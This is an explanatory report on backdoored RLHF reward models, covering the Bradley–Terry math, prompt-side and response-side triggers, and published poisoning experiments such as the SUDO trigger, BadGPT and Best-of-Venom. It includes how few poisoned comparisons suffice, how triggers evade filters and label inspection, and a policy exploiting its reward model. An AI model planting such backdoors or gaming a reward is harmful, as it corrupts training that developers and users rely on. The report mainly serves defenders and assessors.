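# Backdoored Reward Models: How Poisoned Comparisons Teach a Reward Model to Favor a Secret Trigger

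## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and what a backdoor in one is

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, a single number meant to predict how much people would prefer it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to train the language models behind chatbots and assistants. The language model being trained is called the policy. Someone who corrupts part of the reward model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden dependence on a secret word or pattern. The scores can then stay sound on nearly every input and go wrong only when that word or pattern is present.

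Developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer good. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one, so developers collect these comparisons and fit a model to them. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides the process into four stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on sample conversations until it responds conversationally. Second, that model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a person marks the better one. Third, developers fit the reward model to those marks. Fourth, they train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. People judge responses only in the second stage, and the reward model takes over that job in the fourth.

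### What a comparison contains

A comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a winner ("chosen") and a loser ("rejected"). The label only ranks the two responses against each other, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong.

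In the public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, which Rando and Tramèr use for their experiments, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two responses to it. A malicious annotator can therefore put a rare word into a prompt and mark the worse response as the better one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests. It ties the chance that one response beats another to the difference between their scores:

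P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A to the given prompt, and σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. The score of the better response minus the score of the worse one is the margin. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small across all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The margin between them is 0.8, so the model puts the chance that A wins at 69%. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.37, and the training step pushes the two scores further apart with a force of 0.31 (one minus 0.69). If the annotator chose B, by mistake or by design, the loss is 1.17, and the step pushes the other way with a force of 0.69, more than twice as hard. This ratio grows as e to the power of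 the margin, so when the model already favors one response by a margin of 3, a contrary label pushes about twenty times as hard as an agreeing one. Ordinary pairs therefore have less effect as the model learns them, but a handful of pairs that contradict it keep pushing hard until it finds some way to fit them.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A word in the prompt that raised both responses' scores equally would not change which one the model favors. For the same reason, a single raw score, such as 4.1, tells a tester little. Testers usually take comparisons held back from training and count how often the response people preferred gets the higher score. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned reward model, with seven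 billion parameters, reached 73% on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which they call very strong for such a difficult task. A sound reward model can thus disagree with more than a quarter of the human labels, so an error or two is not a sign of poisoning.

### How the scores train a policy

In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Without a brake the policy may drift into text that scores well and serves nobody. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model:

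training reward = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

In this expression, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a response scores 2.0 and the policy is 148 times as likely as the starting model to write it. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses β = 0.1 in its training configuration. With that value, the penalty is 0.5, which reduces the score to 1.5.

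The best policy under this rule writes each response with a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If a planted preference adds 0.5 to the score of some kind of response, it multiplies the odds of that response by about 148 when β is 0.1, but by only 1.6 when β is 1, so anyone judging a policy trained on a suspect reward model needs to know β. The formula describes a limit that real training runs only partly approach, and a response that the starting model almost never writes may not come up in training at all.

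Most of this training uses one of two algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) or GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO keeps each update small and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, so that the policy learns from the difference between the actual and expected reward. GRPO has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, eight in the configuration just mentioned, and rates each against the others. The critic is typically as large as the policy, so removing it roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). Under either algorithm, the reward model can influence the policy only through responses the policy has written.

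Best-of-N selection uses the reward model's scores without training the language model. The language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In an example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user sees the first. If the fourth contained a trigger that added 0.6 points, the user would see that one instead, even though nobody had changed the language model. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling, and the reward model's choices then affect the language model's weights.

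Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on it, so poisoned comparisons affect the policy directly, though they do not control it fully. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs on two models in which 10% of the pairs favored answers hostile to AI whenever AI was the topic. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts.

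Developers can do without learned preferences where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. The work on GRPO's critic, *Small Search Agents* for short, describes a general shift toward such verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for the shift: its developers avoided training a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the learning signal. Verifiable rewards do not rule out backdoors, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes planting one with a small amount of poisoned training data. They also do not cover open-ended writing or conversation, so learned rewards remain in use there. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO with a generative reward model, a language model that gives its judgment in words, as the main source of reward.

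### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning is the malicious alteration of training data in order to change the model that results. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. A backdoor is one possible product of poisoning: behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, the trigger being the word, phrase or pattern that activates it. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned and that lies dormant until the phrase turns up. In a reward model the dormant behavior is a change of score. Rando and Tramèr write the condition as a pair of inequalities, for a trigger placed in the prompt p:

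r(p, better) > r(p, worse)

r(p + trigger, better) < r(p + trigger, worse)

A backdoored reward model scores the better response higher than the worse one, except when the trigger is present, which reverses the order. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test pairs on which the model prefers the better response, and triggered accuracy is the same share after the tester adds the trigger. A working backdoor leaves clean accuracy roughly unchanged and lowers triggered accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy. Triggers can also be placed in a response, where they raise that response's score.

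Comparisons contain many wrong or doubtful labels even without an attacker. Reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward a confident tone over a correct answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes. This ordinary noise does less damage than a backdoor because honest labels on the same kinds of prompts outweigh it. If 90% of annotators prefer the harmless response of two, a reward model that fits their labels exactly has a margin of log 9, or 2.2. Reversing 5% of all labels at random lowers the share to 86% and the margin to 1.8, so the harmless response still wins. An attacker can instead reverse every label on prompts that contain one rare word. Those prompts may be a tiny part of the dataset, but they have no honest labels to offset the reversed ones, so the best fit is a margin of −2.2 where the word occurs and still 2.2 everywhere else.

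Inspecting the labels is a weak defense. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that preferences have no gold standard, so a reviewer cannot reliably tell a poisoned label from an unusual preference. The attack they study reverses selected labels so that the reward model always promotes or always demotes a target outcome. Because it has no trigger, it is poisoning without a backdoor, and a tester who knows which outcomes to examine could observe the effect on ordinary inputs.

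A policy can also exploit a flaw in the reward model that nobody planted. In the first version of Beam's training recipe, quality on held-out comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The same reward model favored long responses, so the developers had to subtract a penalty for length. Such flaws can also go unnoticed. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) cites OpenAI's "goblin" episode, in which a reward signal shaped a deployed model's behavior and escaped notice until a leaked system prompt drew public attention. A backdoor differs from these flaws because its high scores depend on a trigger that honest data rarely or never contains, so ordinary training and testing may never activate it.

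### Who could alter the comparisons

Annotators have the most direct access. Companies hire them through crowdwork sites and outsourcing firms. According to Wu and colleagues, an attacker can sign up as an annotator, bribe existing annotators, open fake accounts, or infect users' devices with software that submits judgments on their behalf. Each route takes resources, which limits how many labels the attacker can change. The buyer of the data sees little of this. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process.

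Users also supply comparisons when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two chatbot answers shown side by side, and some developers train on those choices. Other developers download existing datasets and reward models instead of collecting their own data. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its prompts from Anthropic's public dataset and all its rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model trained by others. Such a team never handles the comparisons used to train the reward model, so inspecting its own data would not reveal a backdoor in that model.

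The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in supply-chain guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026, states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, though it names no preference dataset among the targets. In earlier guidance on data security, three US agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its British and New Zealand counterparts advise developers to digitally sign the data they use for RLHF and to protect user feedback as strictly as training data. Signatures expose tampering that happens after the data is collected, but not false labels given by annotators.

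In a case from November 2026, the security firm malspark found five malicious models that users had downloaded 2,428 times from the sharing site Hugging Face (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). The attackers had rigged the template that formats each conversation, and in two of the models they had also hidden a remote-access program in the file. They didn't use poisoned comparisons, and a file scan can detect this kind of tampering. A backdoor learned from comparisons leaves no foreign code to find, because it consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

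### Three questions for an assessor

The share of comparisons an attack must poison determines who could carry it out, because an attacker can bribe only so many annotators or run only so many accounts.

Training teaches the reward model to respond to whatever feature separates the altered pairs from the rest. That feature could be the exact string the attacker intended, a fragment of it, or something that tends to accompany it. Which one the model learns determines both how a tester might find the backdoor and how often innocent users would set it off.

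A backdoor in a reward model may not transfer to the policy trained with it. An annotator who corrupts comparisons neither writes nor labels the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr, who used the word "SUDO" as their trigger, found the reward model rather easy to poison but the backdoor surprisingly hard to transfer to the policy. A policy can also have a backdoor when its reward model is clean. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the attacker plants the trigger before reinforcement learning begins and never touches the reward.

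## Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the response

An attacker can place a trigger in the prompt or in the response. A trigger in the response can raise the score of any response that contains it. A trigger in the prompt has to change which response scores higher, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and raising their scores equally would not affect the result. A test for one kind of trigger can therefore miss the other.

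### Why a trigger in the prompt cannot be a bonus

Suppose the score of response y to prompt x is a sum of three parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b · [trigger in y] + c · [trigger in x]

Here q(x, y) is the score the response would earn without any trigger, b is a bonus for a trigger in the response, and c is a bonus for a trigger in the prompt. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. Training on comparisons uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt:

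r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) + b · ([trigger in y₁] − [trigger in y₂])

The term with c is the same in both scores, so it cancels and the loss does not contain c. No comparison pushes c up or down, so an attacker could not teach the reward model a value for it even by altering half the dataset.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, states the general rule. It calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. If c = 4 and β = 1, for example, the trigger multiplies the weight of every possible response to that prompt by about 55. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so each response's probability stays the same. A reward model trained on absolute grades could learn c,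 because no subtraction cancels it, but c would still not change the best policy.

A prompt-side trigger therefore needs a term that depends on the prompt and the response together. The simplest such term reverses the model's judgment:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) · (1 − 2 · [trigger in x])

When the trigger is present, a margin of 2 becomes −2 and a margin of −1 becomes 1. Rando and Tramèr define their backdoor with a pair of inequalities that describes this kind of reversal. A narrower version adds points only to responses with a particular feature, such as a hostile tone or a positive verdict, and only when the trigger is in the prompt. If both responses have that feature, or neither does, the trigger doesn't change the margin, so a tester who used only such pairs would miss the backdoor.

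### How the response bonus grows

A response-side trigger needs no such interaction. Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to a response that is 2 points worse than its rival and labels it the winner. When b, the reward the model adds for the trigger, is 0, the triggered response has a probability of σ(−2) = 0.12 of winning, and the false label pushes b up with a gradient of 0.88. At b = 2 the two responses are level. At b = 4 the triggered response leads by 2 points and wins with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and the gradient has fallen to 0.12. Honest comparisons do little to lower b if the trigger is a word that rarely appears in them.

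A bonus of 4 overcomes a deficit of 2 but not one of 6, so it changes the ranking only when the response with the trigger trails by less than the bonus. A reversal has its largest effect on the pairs that the reward model originally scored furthest apart, because reversing a wider margin produces a larger error. Rando and Tramèr observed the reversal pattern in their poisoned models.

### Experiments with triggers in the response

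Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) report an early test of the bonus in an appendix to *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, a paper mainly about whether reward models notice small changes of meaning. They tried two triggers, a single word of praise and a short sentence complimenting the question, and placed each at the start of a response. They altered 1% of the examples in each training set this way and relabeled the altered responses as "human-preferred". They trained two reward models, one built on GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) and one on LLaMA (7 billion), on data from four tasks: answering questions from StackExchange, translation (WMT), summarization (RealSumm) and paraphrasing tweets. To measure the attack success rate, they added the trigger to test responses that people had not preferred and counted how often the reward model now favored them.

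| Trigger in the response | Reward model | StackExchange | WMT | RealSumm | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | GPT-2, 0.1B | 88.6% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Word | LLaMA, 7B | 84.3% | 86.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| Sentence | GPT-2, 0.1B | 89.1% | 90.3% | 87.4% | 90.1% |
| Sentence | LLaMA, 7B | 86.9% | 91.0% | 88.2% | 87.3% |

The sentence trigger worked slightly better than the word trigger in seven of the eight comparisons. The triggers worked almost equally well on models that differed seventyfold in size, although in the same paper the larger models were more robust to small adversarial edits of ordinary text. Clean accuracy never fell by more than three points. It rose in one case, where the LLaMA model with the sentence trigger scored 88.7% on the clean Twitter data, against 83.5% for its unpoisoned counterpart. That model lost about two points on the other three tasks, so the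 Twitter figure may be an error.

These success rates overstate the effect of the poisoning. The unpoisoned LLaMA model already preferred the worse response in about a quarter of ordinary test pairs, so a trigger with no effect would still have had a success rate of about 25%. Shen and colleagues did not report how the triggers affected their unpoisoned models. Since both triggers were expressions of praise, an unpoisoned model might have favored them too.

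Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) supplied that missing baseline in *Best-of-Venom*. Instead of a fixed string, they used a favorable or unfavorable mention of a real company, group or organization, such as Coca-Cola or Planned Parenthood. They describe this as an attack without a trigger word, but this report counts the mention as a response-side trigger because it raises the score of the response that contains it. They used a language model to rewrite preferred responses to include the mention, then added pairs in which the rewritten response beat a rejected one. They also added pairs that taught the reward model to give lower scores to mentions in the opposite tone. The added pairs came to 4.6% of the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset and 1% of a larger set taken from Reddit votes.

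The hardest test compared the rewritten response with the original preferred one, a pairing that never appeared in training. On the Anthropic data, unpoisoned reward models chose the rewritten response 22% of the time and poisoned models chose it 88% of the time. On the Reddit data, the rate rose from 65% to 90%. The poisoned models' rates were almost equal, but poisoning added 66 percentage points on the Anthropic data and 25 on the Reddit data. On both datasets, the poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the unpoisoned models' accuracy.

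The tone of the mention also mattered. When the rewritten response mentioned the target in the opposite tone, the poisoned models trained on Anthropic's data still preferred the original response in 79% of pairs, about the same as the unpoisoned models. A tester who inserted the name without the triggering tone could have missed the backdoor.

Shen and colleagues doubted that such attacks were practical, because most institutions select and guard their training data carefully. Baumgärtner and colleagues counter that developers commonly train on public preference datasets to save money. Open datasets and ready-made reward models have since become more common, which supports Baumgärtner and colleagues' view.

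### Experiments with triggers in the prompt

In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported what they called the first backdoor attack on the reinforcement learning stage of language model training. Their attacker publishes a reward model and a training algorithm, which other people use to train their own language models. The policy was GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward model was built on DistilBERT, a small language model. Each prompt contained a film review from the IMDB dataset and asked whether its emotion was positive or negative. The trigger was a meaningless two-letter string inserted into the question, and the poisoning rate was 10%.

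The poisoned reward model scored 92.5% on clean data, compared with 92.7% for an unpoisoned one, and had an attack success rate of 97.2%. After reinforcement learning, the policy was still right on 92.6% of clean reviews. When the prompt contained the trigger, the policy gave the attacker's answer 98.4% of the time.

These figures are not comparable with those for reward models that rank responses, because IMDB labels each review as positive or negative and the percentages measure sentiment classification. With only two possible answers, the policy also had very little to learn. In both published examples, the policy labels a negative review as positive once the trigger is present. This is equally consistent with a full reversal and with a backdoor that favors the word "positive" regardless of the review. The paper is also imprecise about where the trigger appears. It describes high scores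 for untruthful responses that contain the trigger, but its examples put the trigger in the prompt.

BadGPT is now mainly of historical interest. A few months later, Rando and Tramèr moved the attack to open-ended conversation and limited the attacker to what an annotator can do. Other researchers changed the trigger. *GREAT* (2025) synthesizes triggers from expressions of emotion instead of using one fixed word. In the DPO runs of *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the trigger is a topic. The two responses in each poisoned pair convey similar information, but only the winner takes a negative stance toward AI, so the pair isolates the stance that the topic is supposed to trigger. One of the two trained models also gained 18 percentage points on a measure of helpfulness, which would give a developer a reason to keep the poisoned data.

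*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) provides the cleanest measurement of a prompt-side trigger. It tests a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Rando and Tramèr released, which has a poisoning rate of 10%. The experiment takes pairs that the model ranks correctly and inserts the trigger just before the response begins, leaving both responses unchanged. The trigger reversed 92.5% of these rankings on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

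The same work repeated the test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the better response is the true one. The trigger reversed 96.9% of the correct rankings. The poisoned comparisons had paired harmful responses with harmless ones, not false responses with true ones, so this model appears to have learned something close to a general reversal of its rankings, not just a preference for harmful content.

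A general reversal also turns wrong rankings into right ones. The model ranked 73.9% of the harmlessness pairs correctly without the trigger, so a perfect reversal would reduce its accuracy with the trigger to 26%. A tester who expects a working backdoor to bring that accuracy near zero would underestimate this backdoor.

### Triggers that the model writes itself

In a conversation with several turns, the prompt for the latest response includes everything said before, including the model's own answers. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this to build a backdoor whose trigger, a particular ordinary word, appears in none of the user's messages. A harmless first question leads the model to use the word in its answer. When the user later makes a harmful request, the model complies if its earlier answer contains the word and refuses otherwise.

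The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on four chat models, with no reward model. Each training set held 1,000 conversations. Most were harmless, and the rest came in pairs that shared a first question and a harmful request. In each pair, the conversation with the trigger word in its first answer ended in compliance, and the one without it ended in refusal. When 5% of the training set paired the trigger with compliance, the models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests in conversations where the word appeared. It appeared in 22% to 60% of conversations, though Zhang and colleagues could raise that share to nearly 100% by using other first questions.

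The matched pairs did not make the behavior depend entirely on the word. At the same poisoning rate, the Gemma model refused 99% of harmful requests after an unrelated first turn, but only 83% after a first turn that was meant to produce the word and failed to. Some of its compliance may therefore depend on the topic of the earlier exchange.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly the poisoned LLaMA-2 model's internal state pointed in a direction associated with refusal. They compared 100 pairs of conversations that differed in one word of the first answer. The trigger word weakened the refusal signal in 95 of the pairs, and the average fell from 71.0 to 67.9. The shift is consistent but small, and measuring it does not prove that it causes the model to comply.

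Filters that examine only the user's messages cannot detect a trigger in the model's answer. One such filter, ONION, looks for words that make a text less predictable. With ONION in place, the attack still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time at 5% poisoning. The tests covered only two-turn conversations, with the trigger in the answer just before the harmful request, so they do not show how long the effect would last in a longer conversation.

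When a reward model scores the assistant's first answer, a trigger word in that answer is part of the response y and can earn the bonus b. When the model scores the second answer, the same word is part of the prompt x. Any fixed bonus for the word then applies equally to every second answer being compared and cancels, so the word can matter only by changing which second answer wins. A tester who adds possible triggers only to the user's messages and the final response has therefore not tested the assistant's earlier answers.

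### What each kind requires of the attacker

An attacker needs to influence both the prompt and the label to plant a trigger in the prompt. Each of Anthropic's annotators could do both. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the responses. An annotator who only ranks could no longer insert a secret word into the prompt, but could still rank dishonestly whenever a prompt touched on a chosen topic.

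Response-side triggers are harder for an annotator to plant, because a model writes the responses. An annotator who only ranks them can reward a feature that already varies between them, such as tone or the mention of a product, but cannot add a rare string. Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who edits the training data, and Baumgärtner and colleagues assume one who adds finished pairs to a public dataset. An assessor can therefore use the origin of the comparisons to judge which kind of trigger is more likely. Data from hired annotators who write their own prompts is more exposed to prompt-side triggers, and a downloaded dataset is exposed to both.

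### How visible each kind is

Suppose an attacker poisons 100 of 10,000 comparisons with a rare word. If the word is in the responses, it appears in 100 chosen responses and hardly any rejected ones. Ranking words by how much more often they appear in chosen responses than in rejected ones would put it at the top. If the word is in the prompts, each occurrence belongs to one chosen and one rejected response, so the two counts are equal and the only evidence is in the labels. A reviewer could use a second reward model, trained on other data, and check whether its agreement with the labels drops sharply on prompts that contain a particular word.

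Counting works less well when the trigger is natural language, because unpoisoned responses also mention well-known companies. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their rewritten responses were very similar to the originals in wording and meaning, and they conclude that searching for poisoned pairs is ineffective against their attack.

Once a policy is in use, a trigger in the response is easier to notice than one in the prompt, because it appears in the output people read. A prompt trigger can go unnoticed until someone uses it.

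### What each kind does to the policy

When the trigger is in the response, the bonus b does not depend on the prompt, so the reward model rewards the policy for writing the trigger everywhere. Under the formula for the best policy, a bonus of 4 with β = 1 multiplies the odds of a triggered response by about 55, even on prompts where the trigger makes no sense.

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained a language model in three rounds, each time on the responses that the poisoned reward model had scored highest. When the attack's goal was favorable mentions of a target, the model ended up praising the target in at least 95% of its responses for all six targets on the Anthropic data and four of the six on the Reddit data. It did so even when the prompt had nothing to do with the target. They call this result over-aggressive, since an attacker might want the mention only on certain prompts. The poisoned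 responses had also been in the data for the model's first fine-tuning, so the reward model was not the only cause.

A prompt-side trigger rewards the policy for behaving differently only on prompts that contain the trigger. If the trigger turns a margin of 2 into −2 and β is 1, the odds between the two responses shift by the same factor of 55 on those prompts, but do not change on others. BadGPT's policy behaves this way, with nearly normal accuracy on clean reviews and the attacker's answer on triggered ones. Sampling the policy's responses to ordinary prompts and looking for odd repetitions could therefore expose a response-side backdoor, but would miss a prompt-side one.

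### Test pairs for each side

A tester who suspects that a word is a trigger can estimate its response-side bonus without human labels. The tester scores a response, adds the word, scores it again under the same prompt, and subtracts the first score from the second. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels, so the difference is b plus any change in score caused by the word's effect on the quality of the text.

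The same shortcut fails for a word in the prompt. Suppose the better of two responses scores 3.0 and the worse one 1.0, and that with the word in the prompt they score 5.5 and 7.5. A tester who followed only the better response would see its score rise by 2.5 and might conclude that the word is harmless or even favorable. In fact the margin has gone from 2 to −2. The reversal alone would have turned the scores into −3.0 and −1.0, and an arbitrary c of 8.5 lifted them to 5.5 and 7.5. Because c can hide the reversal in this way, a prompt-side test always needs two responses and a comparison of margins:

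effect of the trigger = [r(x + trigger, better) − r(x + trigger, worse)] − [r(x, better) − r(x, worse)]

Here the effect is −4. The next table gives the expected margins for three reward models on a pair whose normal margin is 2. One is sound and is unaffected by the word, one has learned to give a bonus of 4 to responses that contain it, and one has learned to reverse its preferences when the word is in the prompt.

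| Position of the trigger | Sound model | Response bonus, b = 4 | Reversal by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| In the prompt | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| In the worse response | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| In the better response | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| In both responses | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A test that changes only the prompt or only the responses can miss a backdoor triggered by the other. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides an example. Besides the prompt-side trigger, the paper tested adding stock phrases to the responses, with a warning on the better one and an endorsement on the worse one, and tried up to five combinations per pair. On the harmlessness data, these phrases reversed 33% and 36% of the correct rankings of two Skywork reward models, 76% of those of Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, and 27% of those of the model with the planted prompt-side trigger. The backdoored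 model therefore looks the most robust of the four when the tester changes only the responses.

Nobody is known to have poisoned the other three models, so those figures also show why a response-side test needs controls. A phrase may change the winner simply because it is persuasive. The tester should try the suspected trigger on a comparable reward model trained on other data, and try other words of similar length and rarity on the suspect model. A prompt-side test also needs these control words, especially if it starts with pairs that the model ranks correctly, because any change to those rankings lowers accuracy.

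Plotting the margins with the trigger against the margins without it helps to tell the two mechanisms apart. When the trigger gives the worse response a plain bonus, every margin falls by about the same amount, so the points lie along a rising line shifted downward. When a trigger in the prompt reverses preferences, the line slopes down. Testing for a trigger that favors only one kind of content requires pairs that differ in that content, such as one harmful and one harmless response. For conversations with several turns, the tester can follow Zhang and colleagues and change only one word in an earlier answer.

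The last row of the table, with the trigger in both responses, is a control for the response side. If the trigger adds a plain bonus, both raw scores should rise by 4 and the margin should return to 2, because the bonus cancels just as c does in the prompt. That result would mean the trigger is acting as a bonus and the model can still rank the better response above the worse one. If the margin stays reversed, the trigger must instead be changing how the model scores the rest of the response. The tester should examine it as an interaction, using the same varied pairs as for a trigger in the prompt.

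## How many poisoned comparisons are enough

Rando and Tramèr poisoned 212 of about 42,500 comparisons, which made a reward model rank most test pairs wrongly whenever the trigger appeared. One hired annotator could plausibly produce that many, while several thousand would take a group of annotators or control of the dataset. But 212 was the smallest number they tried, so fewer might work. The result also comes from one dataset and one kind of backdoor, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what they counted as success.

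### Measuring the effect of a trigger

A tester measures clean and triggered accuracy on the same pairs, and repeats both measurements on an unpoisoned reward model as a control. A drop from clean to triggered accuracy is evidence of poisoning only if it is larger than the control's drop.

How far accuracy falls when the trigger is present helps show whether the trigger reverses the reward model's rankings or only confuses it. If it only confused the model, the scores would carry no information about which response people preferred, and the model would be right about half the time. To score well below 50%, the model must still distinguish the better response from the worse one, but rank them in the wrong order. An accuracy of 30% requires as much information about people's preferences as an accuracy of 70%, because reversing every ranking would raise 30% to 70%.

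A model that guesses can score somewhat below 50% by chance when the test is small. On 2,200 pairs, it would score between 48% and 52% about 95% of the time. On 100 pairs, the range would be 40% to 60%, so a tester could not tell a triggered accuracy of 42% from guessing.

A result near 50% is ambiguous even in a large test. Let a be the clean accuracy, t the triggered accuracy, and f the share of rankings that the trigger reverses. If the trigger reverses right and wrong rankings equally often, then

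t = a · (1 − f) + (1 − a) · f, so f = (a − t) / (2a − 1)

With a clean accuracy of 74%, reversing half of the rankings gives a triggered accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, but the score margins would differ. A confused model would give the two responses similar scores, so its margins would shrink toward zero, while a model that reverses half of its rankings would still produce wide margins, some in each direction.

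### From 212 poisoned pairs to 4,253

To simulate a malicious annotator, Rando and Tramèr poisoned a random subset of the comparisons in the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset. They added the word SUDO to the end of each prompt in the subset and swapped the labels so that the more harmful response became the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of open language models from Meta, on the preferred responses from both halves of the dataset, including the poisoned ones. Finally, they added a layer that outputs a score to each model and trained the models on the harmlessness comparisons.

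Each reward model was tested on about 2,200 pairs, once unchanged and once with SUDO added to every prompt. In the table below, the last column for each model gives f, calculated from the published accuracies. Rando and Tramèr give the number of poisoned pairs only for the lowest and highest rates, so the other counts are calculated from the rate and the size of the dataset.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | 7B clean | 7B triggered | 7B reversed | 13B clean | 13B triggered | 13B reversed |
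|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 0% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 65% | 75.0% | 45.1% | 60% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 66% | 75.8% | 42.0% | 66% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 74% | 76.4% | 29.5% | 89% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 91% | 76.0% | 31.4% | 86% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 95% | 77.0% | 28.7% | 89% |
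| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 97% | 75.2% | 28.4% | 93% |

The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.05% in one place. This is a misprint for 0.5%, since 4,253 pairs are 10% of the data and 212 pairs are therefore 0.5%.

In the unpoisoned models, SUDO changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so the word has no effect of its own. After training with 212 poisoned pairs, SUDO lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 42.5%, about seven standard errors below what guessing would give. Doubling the number of pairs did not lower it further. Accuracy fell again as the poisoning rate rose to about 5%, then leveled off just above the 26% that a complete reversal would give. Clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the unpoisoned model's at every rate.

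*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested for reversal pair by pair, which gives more direct evidence than an average can. In the 7B model with 10% poisoning, the trigger SUDO reversed 92.5% of the correct rankings, or 1,580 pairs, whereas a model reduced to guessing would have reversed about 855. Together with the triggered accuracy of 27.2%, this implies that SUDO also corrected about 83% of the rankings the model had got wrong. The formula's assumption that these two shares are equal is therefore only roughly right, and its results are best treated as estimates.

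Accuracy measures only whether each margin is positive or negative, so two models with the same triggered accuracy can differ in how much extra reward they give to a harmful answer. When Rando and Tramèr plotted the margins with the trigger against those without it, the negative relationship typical of a reversal became stronger as the poisoning rate rose. Because they normalized both axes, their plots do not show how many points the trigger moved the score.

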